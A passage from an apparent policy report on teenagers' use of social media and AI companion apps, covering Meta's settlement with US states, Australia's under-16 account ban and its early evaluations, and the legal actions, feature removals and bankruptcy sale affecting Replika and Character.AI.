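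The agreement's definition of a new platform excludes any product whose primary function is an AI chatbot, along with products built mainly for private messaging, games, virtual reality or video editing, PPC Land reports. An AI companion app therefore cannot become a new platform under the agreement, regardless of how many teenagers use it or for how long. Most would fail the test anyway because their users talk to a chatbot instead of posting videos for one another. The exclusion matters for a companion app that adds a feed where users share and like what they have made.

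Meta's stricter limits and the conditional payments can take effect even if no chatbot company does anything, and the attorneys general gain nothing under the agreement by obtaining time limits from those companies. Meta argues in its announcement that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". They could move to a chatbot that is available at 1 a.m., and the agreement has no mechanism to address that.

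The exclusion gives chatbot companies no legal protection. The judgment binds only Meta, so even a company that met the definition would take on no duties. States can still sue the makers of AI companions or pass laws about them. The exclusion also does not cover every product that contains a chatbot. The agreement names Snap as one of the three rivals even though Snapchat includes My AI.

It is less clear how the judgment applies when a teenager talks to Meta's own chatbots within Instagram or Facebook. Messaging does not count towards the two hours and stays open at night, so chatbot conversations would also be exempt if they count as messaging. The states also kept the right to pursue certain investigations of Meta listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so the public cannot tell from the judgment whether any of those investigations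 concern chatbots.

### Objections to the deal

Meta denies the states' allegations and any liability. The agreement sets no standard of care for other places, and other plaintiffs generally cannot use it as evidence against the company. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the changes as a continuation of the company's existing protections for teenagers.

Some lawyers think the states obtained terms by agreement that no court would have ordered. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports objections that several terms would fail under the First Amendment if a law imposed them. Court rulings lend this view some support. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's attempt to hide like counts by statute, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 barred families from demanding certain design changes, including default time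 limits and night blocks. A company can agree to limits that a government could not impose, but Meta did so under pressure, including from a trial already under way. Other platforms could still fight the same terms in court.

Platform law scholar Daphne Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects to the conditional $5 billion, which she describes as a bounty for imposing rules on Meta's competitors. She knows of no precedent for it. The danger is that attorneys general will judge a settlement with YouTube partly by how much money it releases from Meta. Still, there is a sound reason to want competitors to accept similar rules, because when researchers paid people to leave Instagram, all the time they saved went to other apps. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, reports that researchers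 think the settlement will work only if those companies join.

Campaigners mostly welcomed the deal but wanted more. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson that it was "not perfect" but included many of the protections her organisation had fought for. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that the settlement does not change the data practices that drive the harm. Nor does it resolve the thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

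Florida, which had helped lead the original investigation, and New Mexico did not join the settlement. New Mexico has so far done better in court than it probably would have by settling. Its two awards over child safety total $942 million, while New Jersey, which has more than four times as many people, will receive between $525 million and about $752 million from the settlement. But the settling states have a guaranteed payment schedule and product rules that Meta has accepted, while an appeal could reduce or overturn New Mexico's awards.

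### Deadlines and early moves

TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026 on terms that look similar to Meta's. It agreed to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller points out that the terms differ, which could matter if the states have to decide whether TikTok's limits are equivalent to Meta's. Even if they are, YouTube and Snapchat would still have to adopt them.

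Meta's deadlines for changing the apps had not arrived by early December 2026. The pauses and the chronological feed option are due in late December, most of the other product changes in late February 2027, and the age assurance system in late August. The time limits should therefore start more than 16 years after Instagram's launch.

Researchers may then be able to measure the limits' effects. If Meta applies the limits only where a government has settled, Florida's teenagers could serve as a comparison group, provided the state does not adopt similar limits in some other way. Researchers could also compare users just under and just over 18, but only with Meta's records.

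## Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts

On 10 December 2025, 15 years after Instagram launched, Australia became the first country to bar people under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. The law tries to remove these accounts, whereas Britain's design code and Meta's American settlement restrict what teenagers' accounts can do.

Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act on 29 November 2024, giving companies just over a year to prepare. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal eClinicalMedicine, cites a government-commissioned study in which 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70% of the users had seen harmful content, about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour, and more than half had experienced online bullying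 or similar abuse. Like the FTC's 1998 count of websites that collected children's data, these figures show how common an experience was. The study's figures don't establish how many children would have avoided these harms without an account.

### What the law requires

A platform must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from creating or keeping accounts. The Act does not prescribe a technology, so each company chooses its own checks. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, told companies to prepare to find and remove under-16s' existing accounts, stop children from changing their listed age or signing up again, and run fair systems for reports and appeals, according to its first evaluation report, *Early days, early insights* (2026). It also told them that a self-declared age is not enough. A platform that never checks ages therefore risks a penalty, whereas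 COPPA gives platforms an incentive not to check.

Before the law took effect, the regulator concluded that it covered Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies must judge for themselves whether the law covers their services, and only a court can settle a disagreement unless the minister makes a rule about it. None of the ten is an AI companion app, and Australia regulates those apps separately.

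A company that fails in its duty risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, about US$35 million. Children who keep accounts and parents who help open them face no penalty, because the Act gives them no duties. Putting the duty on companies is practical because they run the sign-up pages and can check millions of users at once, and because a child who feared a fine might not tell an adult about something frightening she had seen on a forbidden account.

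The law also restricts only accounts. A child can still watch YouTube videos without logging in, or use an older brother's profile. Without her own account she can still see much of the content, but she generally can't post, message friends or receive notifications, so she loses many of the features that draw people back.

### Account ownership after three months

The regulator surveyed 4,121 parent-child pairs, with children aged 10 to 16, in November and December 2025, just before the law took effect. In March and April 2026 it surveyed 1,021 of those families again. Its main analysis covers the 803 children who were still under 16.

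The share of these children with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The share with a YouTube account fell most, from 33.2% to 23.3%, and the shares with Snapchat and TikTok accounts fell less. The changes for Instagram and Facebook were too small to distinguish from chance.

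Among children followed from before the law to after it, 37% had an account at both times and 5% had acquired one in the meantime. Another 13% had lost or given up every account, but most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only 3% of the children went from having an account to not using any of the ten platforms.

Other surveys found similar results. Seven in ten account holders in the regulator's sample still had an account, a figure similar to that in an earlier survey of parents, which the regulator published in March. In a poll for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had accounts before the law still had access to one, TechSpot reports.

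Since the regulator enforces the law, it has an interest in blaming the platforms for disappointing results. To reduce the risk of bias, it had Stanford University's Social Media Lab help design the study, advise on the analysis and review the findings, according to *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The sample is less reassuring, because only 475 of the 1,021 families came from a panel recruited at random. The Social Research Centre, which ran the survey, explains in its technical report, *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), that the other 546 came from a commercial panel that does not recruit at random, and that it used statistical weights to reduce the resulting bias.

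Attitudes changed more than behaviour. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the law to 74.0% three months later. The share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. But among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some children may have begun to hide their use, or some parents may have assumed the law had ended it.

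### How children kept their accounts

The regulator asked the children who still had accounts why they still had them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
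| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the limit | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which disguises a user's location | 7.4% |

Most of these children didn't need technical skill to keep their accounts. Some of the false ages may be left over from the old minimum of 13, because a child who lied to meet it stays listed as older than she is. A platform can also estimate age from a user's behaviour without asking, so some children who said nobody had asked them may have passed a check without noticing.

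About 20% of children who still had a Snapchat account said its age check had got their age wrong, compared with about 15% on TikTok and 9% on Facebook and Instagram. The survey asked only children who still had accounts, which left out everyone a check had correctly removed, so these figures are not error rates like the ones that Meta's American settlement caps. A platform that checked more children would also make more mistakes for them to report.

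### The University of Newcastle study

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and surveyed 408 of them again about three months afterwards. Their independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, was led from the University of Newcastle in New South Wales and published in the medical journal BMJ.

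More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. About two-thirds had encountered some kind of age check. The most common was a request to state their age, which the regulator had already told companies was not enough by itself. The next most common was a request for a selfie. Some had used a fake account (15% to 19%), someone else's account (9% to 29%) or a private browser window (6% to 11%). Only 2% to 3% had used a VPN or a similar tool.

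Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, and hardly changed among the youngest. If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would have risen similarly without the law, then the law reduced their use by more than 9 percentage points. But the older group had only about 100 people, and their use may have risen for reasons that did not apply to younger teenagers.

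Barnes and colleagues contrast these results with Britain, where visits to pornographic websites fell by 30% to 50% after the sites had to check ages. Part of that fall may not be real, because VPN subscriptions surged at the same time and a VPN can make a British visitor appear to be abroad. Still, checking every visitor's age is a real obstacle, and Australian platforms had not put a comparable one in front of most children. Teenagers also have a stronger motive to get back onto a platform where their friends are.

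Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, wrote in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association* that the studies all suggest "a simple ban is ineffective". The studies support a narrower claim, that a ban is ineffective when platforms don't check most children's ages, because neither tested a well-enforced ban.

### What the two designs can show

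Neither study includes a comparison country. The regulator surveyed the same children before and after the law, so its results also reflect everything else that changed over those months. The first survey ran from the end of the school year into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time, which probably explains why the children reported doing more homework. The children were also a few months older, and since older children use social media more, account ownership might have risen without the law. These two effects could push the results in opposite directions. Surveying children at the same times in a country with a similar school calendar and no age limit would have shown how large they were.

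Barnes and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares Australians just under 16 with Australians just over 16. The law applies only to the younger group, and the two groups should otherwise be very similar. If daily social media use jumps sharply at the sixteenth birthday, the law is the likely cause.

The method needs many people close to the cutoff, and this study had few. The main estimate for daily use relied on 49 people below the cutoff and 38 above it. The estimated gap was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -92 to +83, which is consistent with almost any effect. The researchers had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points, so it could easily have missed a modest success.

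Even a much larger study of this kind would measure the effect only at age 16, where the law probably works least well. Software that estimates age from a face can tell an 11-year-old from a 16-year-old far more easily than it can distinguish two people born a few weeks apart. The law might therefore keep many younger children off the platforms and still produce no visible jump at 16. The comparison also misses effects on groups of friends, since a 15-year-old whose classmates have left Instagram has less reason to use it, and so does a classmate who has just turned 16.

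### Use of AI chatbots and other services

The regulator found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants and companions, which some children might turn to if the law pushed them off social media. In the Newcastle study, 23% to 40% of participants, depending on age group, thought they were spending less time with AI companions since the law began, and 8% to 12% thought they were spending more.

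This is only weak evidence that an age limit for social media will not lead children to use chatbots instead. Few children had lost access to social media, so few had a reason to look for a substitute. The regulator also asked about homework help and companionship in a single question, which could hide a shift from one to the other.

Both surveys found more use of messaging apps. In the regulator's survey, the share of children who used them at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Daily online gaming rose slightly, as did use of Pinterest and Reddit. Of those two, only Reddit was on the regulator's list.

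### Why three months says little about wellbeing

The regulator found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. About two-thirds of the children (65.4%) said the law had not affected them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before the law began, 43.8% had expected a negative effect. Some children who lost accounts missed group chats about sport or schoolwork, while others were glad to spend less time on their phones.

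The survey could hardly have detected an average benefit. Adults who left Facebook in the large American trial gained 0.06 standard deviations. If the 13% of Australian children who no longer had an account had each gained that much, the average gain across the whole sample would have been less than 0.01. Even if every account had disappeared, the average gain at the same effect size would have been about 0.03. The smallest statistically significant change the regulator found on any measure was 0.09.

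Children may benefit more than adults did, especially if their friends leave at the same time. A law might do more good for those who reach 13 without ever joining. Nobody can observe these effects after three months. The regulator's plan treats wellbeing as a medium- to long-term outcome that depends on platforms first removing the accounts.

Longer studies are under way. The regulator planned further surveys for mid-2026, late 2026 and late 2027, and is also collecting phone usage records from some participants. Newcastle's researchers planned to survey their participants again in December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate four-wave study of young adolescents' mental health. Keeping participants will be difficult. The Social Research Centre expected to retain 78% of its randomly recruited panel after two years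 but only 8% of its commercial panel, which supplied most of the original sample.

Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a later survey of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, conducted in July 2026 and published in JAMA Pediatrics that December. It found that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one since the law began. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the results do not suggest that the law was working much better after seven months than after three.

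### Enforcement and the government's reply

The government has blamed the companies and defended the law. In June 2026 it announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said that "there are still too many children on social media" (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). The plans would also let the regulator demand evidence from other firms, such as suppliers of age checks, and obtain board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). These records could matter a great deal, because the regulator needs to know what a company did before it can argue that the company's steps were unreasonable.

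After the evaluation came out in July, the government compared the law to minimum drinking ages (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). An imperfect age limit can still reduce drinking and give parents more authority, and the change in attitudes partly supports this argument. But a drinking age also depends on sellers asking for proof of age, and half of the children who still had accounts said their platform had not asked for it.

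The government said platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts by June, and Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). These totals don't show how many children are off social media. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the protocol for the regulator's study, estimated that the law would affect about 1,194,000 young people. The 5 million accounts amount to more than four for each of them, so they must include many second accounts, repeat sign-ups or accounts that nobody was using.

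The regulator announced in March that it was moving towards enforcement. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the communications minister said the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The regulator does not appear to have filed the case by early December. As with the British children's code, companies may have felt little urgency while none had been punished. A court would have to decide for the first time what "reasonable steps" means.

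In November the High Court, Australia's highest court, heard two challenges to the law (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)). The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argues that the law breaches the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit raises similar objections, adds privacy concerns, and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms. The government told the judges that the law was a "modest" step to minimise harm (The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

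### Countries that moved before the results

Other governments began pursuing restrictions before Australia's results were known. In November 2025, before the Australian law took effect, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for social media bans. By February 2026, France, Spain and Greece had said they would pursue their own. By June, the French National Assembly had passed a bill to keep children under 15 from having accounts, with provisions for parental consent, and the British government had announced plans to stop platforms from offering services to under-16s. Barnes and colleagues mention the British plans and list Slovenia, Poland, Denmark and Malaysia among the countries considering limits. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Norway and Türkiye.

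These governments committed to a national age limit before anyone had shown that one could keep most children off the platforms, or could know whether it would make children happier. They can reasonably argue that Australia's early results reflect weak enforcement, and that they could enforce their own limits better.

The spread of these laws could still improve the evidence. Countries will start on different dates and choose different ages, so researchers could compare children in countries where a limit is in force with children in countries where it has yet to start, as economists compared American colleges before and after Facebook arrived. Governments would need to survey children before their laws start, as Australia did, and ask the same questions as each other. The comparison will become harder as fewer countries remain without a limit.

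## Replika and Character.AI: two companion apps restricted after launch

The makers of Replika and Character.AI, the best-known apps built for companionship, each withdrew a central feature after millions of people had started using it. No law written for chatbots required either change. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after an order from a privacy regulator. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, while several families were suing it over the deaths or mental health crises of their teenage children.

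### The Italian order against Replika

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017. The app grew quickly during the pandemic, with half a million downloads in April 2020 alone. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) describes how Replika's design makes the companion seem alive. New users answer a long questionnaire about what they want and about their mental health. The companion then appears as an animated figure in its own room, with a diary that suggests it has been busy while the app was closed.

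Basic conversation on Replika was free. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, could make the companion a romantic partner or spouse and engage in erotic role-play with it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

On 3 February 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

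The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had applied since 2018. Luka asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age, and the app did not block users who said they were minors. The law also requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. The authority reasoned that a contract with users could not be Luka's legal basis, because a child cannot make a valid contract of that kind under Italian law. It added that an app designed to affect people's moods poses greater risks to those who are still growing up or emotionally fragile.

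Like the FTC's 1998 count of children's websites, the case did not depend on proof of harm, because an inspector can confirm that an age check is missing by signing up. Luka also gained no advantage under the GDPR by never asking users their age, as it could have under COPPA.

Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for adults and minors in every country. The removal went beyond the authority's complaint, which concerned minors and people in Italy. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

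The authority did not announce its €5 million fine until May 2025. It found that in February 2023 Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, explained its practices poorly and did not check ages. It also found that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient, and it opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model behind the app.

### How Replika's users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues first measured how attached Replika's users were by asking 101 of them, recruited from Reddit forums about the app, to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. The list ran from a stranger to a close family member and included a favourite brand and a favourite app. Replika came second on all three measures, behind a close family member and ahead of a close friend.

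A second survey asked 120 users to imagine losing various things for ever. On a 100-point scale of how much they would mourn each loss, they gave a pet 75, Replika 64 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing a favourite app, and the two differed only on questions about grief.

Both surveys sampled enthusiasts. In the first, 72% of respondents paid a monthly subscription, and they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests they were more solitary than most people. The second was distributed on Replika's official channels with the help of its chief executive. The results describe the users with the most to lose from a sudden change and probably overstate the average user's attachment.

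To study the change itself, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts written in January and February 2023 by 3,784 people in forums with "replika" in their names. They used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral.

| Posts per day | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 60 |
| Negative | 23 | 141 |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by about one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by about four after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so the season or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the rise. The negativity lasted for nearly a month, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

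The change almost certainly caused the outcry. Its effect on users' mental health is much less clear, because total posts roughly quadrupled, from about 93 a day to 374. Some people who had rarely posted probably came to the forums because they were upset, while others who did not mind said nothing. Post counts can therefore show a surge of distress, but not how many users felt it or how badly.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to what they call identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion had become someone else. The companion was still available under the same name, but it now rebuffed its user. That would explain why people described the update as rejection or bereavement, and it implies that a company can harm users without shutting their companion down.

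### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Two former Google researchers started Character.AI in 2021, and the app opened to the public the following year. Its users had created more than 10 million characters by the time it passed 20 million users, according to *How do teens really use AI companions?* (2026). Unlike Replika, it encourages people to move between characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users, describes how the company sent people emails from new characters to draw them back.

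Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed their technology that summer. She alleged that the product's design had contributed to her son's deteriorating mental health. Other families later sued as well.

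Although a chatbot has no right to free speech, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output because users have a right to receive it, as they would with a novel or a video game. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, declined to dismiss most of the case. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was not ready at that early stage to treat the output of a language model as speech. She also let Garcia pursue product liability claims over defects in the app's design, rather than over the ideas its characters expressed.

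The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding the free speech question. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app had contributed to a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges can disagree with it, so a state that regulates what a companion may write still cannot be sure the rule would survive a free speech challenge.

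Meta's settlement with the states is a public court order with an auditor and fixed limits. Because the families' settlements were secret, they gave the public no comparable way to check how Character.AI treats teenagers.

### Ending open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI had already tried parental controls and stricter content filters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and shorten that limit over the following weeks. It also introduced a new age-assurance system. Fortune (2025) reported that the company cited regulators' inquiries as one of its reasons.

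The company was under pressure from families, who had been suing for a year, and from lawmakers. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had proposed a national ban on companions for minors the day before the announcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, and that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done.

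Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways. The main replacement for open chat was Stories, in which a user picks characters and a genre and then chooses between set options. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* describes safety advocates as unconvinced by Stories. The format does remove the feature that most resembles a relationship, because a teenager can no longer type whatever is on her mind and receive a personal reply.

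The age limit could work only as well as the company could tell users' ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* calls the company's earlier enforcement weak because a child could sign up with a false age, and notes that young people still seemed to be getting in. Australian children kept many of their social media accounts in the same way.

### What happened to the teenagers

No published study appears to have tracked where Character.AI's under-18 users went or how they fared. They may have moved to other companion apps, turned to ChatGPT, lied about their age, or spent the time with friends. Adults whom researchers paid to leave Instagram spent the time on other apps, so a move to another chatbot is plausible but unproven.

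The available evidence is testimony from teenagers. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, quotes one who wrote "I cried over it for days" and another who grieved for the memories shared with the bots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines teenagers' accounts of relying too much on companion chatbots. Some wanted protection for younger users, including a bar on sexual material, but objected that a total restriction also took away comfort and creative play. Those who had used a chatbot to cope with hard times wanted time to adjust and a replacement.

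Drexel University (2026) describes research suggesting that young users also worry that their attachments to chatbots are becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline. A teenager can miss a chatbot badly and still believe that she used it too much.

The cutoff was an unusually good opportunity for research. Character.AI could have surveyed users before 25 November and again some months later, then compared 17-year-olds who lost open-ended chat with 18-year-olds who kept it. If its age checks worked, access would have differed more clearly between the two groups than it did in Australia, where most children with accounts kept them. The company does not appear to have published such a comparison, and neither the regulators who questioned it nor the families who sued it made it do so.

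### Sudden endings on other apps

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with a companion. The cases cover 19 products, including three general assistants. The researchers compared Reddit posts before and after each event, using other forums to account for background trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking rose immediately after these events.

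They also scored each event on four risks: how far the change cut off the relationship, how vulnerable the users were, how poorly the company communicated, and how little help it gave with the transition. Reactions were worse where the company removed or severely restricted the features that sustained the relationship, and tended to be worse where it offered few forms of help, such as a way to export chats or keep using an older version.

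The researchers' choice of events makes the overall rise less surprising. Unless users had lost the companion altogether, they included an event only if there was already a record of users reacting badly. This is less of a problem for comparing events to learn why some unpopular changes provoked more distress than others.

Do and colleagues also review earlier research on how to end a relationship more gently. In one researcher's survey of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate, many described its shutdown as a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who were cut off without warning. The warning helped strongly attached people most.

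Distress at losing a companion does not show that having one was good for the user. People who quit smoking also feel worse at first, as did people in some short trials of quitting social media. Researchers cannot tell short withdrawal from lasting damage using Reddit posts from the first days after a change. They would have to follow the same users for months.

### The harms that users report

Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 adults who had used companions for between four months and five years. They distinguish harms that have already happened, including unrequested sexual or violent content and safety features that made users feel ashamed of their attachment, from conditions that may cause harm later, including emotional dependency.

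The interviewees mostly dealt with these problems alone. They set their own limits, hid their use from people who might mock it and gave up on privacy, because they saw no useful way to complain to the company. They opposed both a ban and having no rules. All 20 came from online forums for companion users, so the interviews show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are, and they may miss people who quit in distress.

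Some of this conflicts with how the two companies acted. A safety measure can itself harm a user who values a companion, particularly if it makes the companion suddenly cold. Eom and colleagues point out that the company controls whether the relationship continues, while the user bears the consequences when it changes.

Regulators have given much less attention to the apps' design. Rauh and colleagues tested Replika and four other popular companion apps by following a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription, while two researchers recorded each app's features. All five had substantial dark patterns, the kind of manipulative design that California's code tried to ban. Across the five, they counted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information. HiWaifu, one of the other four, showed users a full-screen video advertisement whenever they opened a chat and suggested similar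 characters whenever they closed one.

Rauh and colleagues chose their apps in November 2025, more than two and a half years after the Italian order. By then Luka had added age checks, removed a feature and partly restored it, but its app still used techniques for keeping and charging users. The Italian authority had not required Luka to remove them because its ruling covered data and children's access. The researchers did not test whether these techniques harm anyone.

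### Bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems and warned that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. A shutdown would have abruptly cut off users again, this time including adults.

Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy mainly to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability for harm will drive companion companies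 out of business.

Character.AI's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors. Some accounts contained discussions of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The buyer would also receive IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users.

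Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI selected it. The company at first asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, then named it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Under the proposed contract, the buyer would not have had to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

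A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected on 24 November, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information. They asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. They also argued that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards required by state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from its opening offer of $10 million in cash. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The two sums total about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023. On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and would not receive under-18s' accounts or data (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section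 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

The exclusion meets one of the states' main demands, but it depends on the age the company has on record, so the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult would be transferred. It also may not cover chats that someone wrote to a character at 16 if that person has since turned 18, although the states had specifically objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors. The company did not say whether it would delete the data it is holding back.

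### Comparing the regulator and the lawsuits

| | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2017 | 2022 |
| First major legal action | Regulator's order, February 2023 | Family's lawsuit, October 2024 |
| Main restriction | February 2023 | November 2025 |
| Notice to users | None | 27 days, with a shrinking daily limit |
| People affected | Users of erotic role-play worldwide | Under-18s |
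| Restored | For earlier users, after seven weeks | No |

The Italian regulator's action led to a change in Replika within days, while the lawsuits against Character.AI took 13 months to have an effect. Luka faced an immediate ban on using Italians' data, with a large fine to follow. Character.AI could contest each claim for years while its product stayed available, and it acted 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death. A lawsuit of this kind can also be brought only after someone has been injured, whereas the Italian authority needed only to show that Replika lacked an adequate age check.

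The order against Replika came more than five years after the app launched, and the privacy law behind it had applied for almost all of that time. Character.AI restricted teenagers about three years after launch. Both companies still moved much faster than Instagram, which took almost 11 years to make new accounts for under-16s private by default. Nobody waited for a trial showing that either app harmed teenagers.

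The speed of the change hurt Replika's users, who lost a feature they had paid for without warning or explanation. A 20-day deadline encourages a company to remove whatever looks riskiest, and Luka, not the authority, chose what to remove and from whom. Character.AI gave a month's notice and lowered its time limit in stages, which was closer to the recommendations in research on endings. It is unknown whether this spared its teenagers much distress, because nobody measured distress the same way on both apps.

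Luka's partial reversal suggests a way to limit the damage. The company restored the old version only for people who had already signed up, which kept their relationships intact, while new users never formed a bond around the missing feature. That works for adults, but at Character.AI it would have let the teenagers who were already most attached keep open-ended chat, and the families' lawyers were most worried about those users. For them, a gradual withdrawal with advance notice, a chance to save their conversations and a referral to human help seems better than leaving their access unchanged or cutting them off overnight. No regulator or court imposed such terms on either company.

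The two restrictions also differ in how long they will last. European privacy law still binds Luka, and the Italian authority can return to the case, as it did in 2025. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s began as company policy. A new owner could in principle drop it, except where newer state laws on companion chatbots or a bankruptcy court condition forbid it.

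## ChatGPT: evidence on emotional reliance

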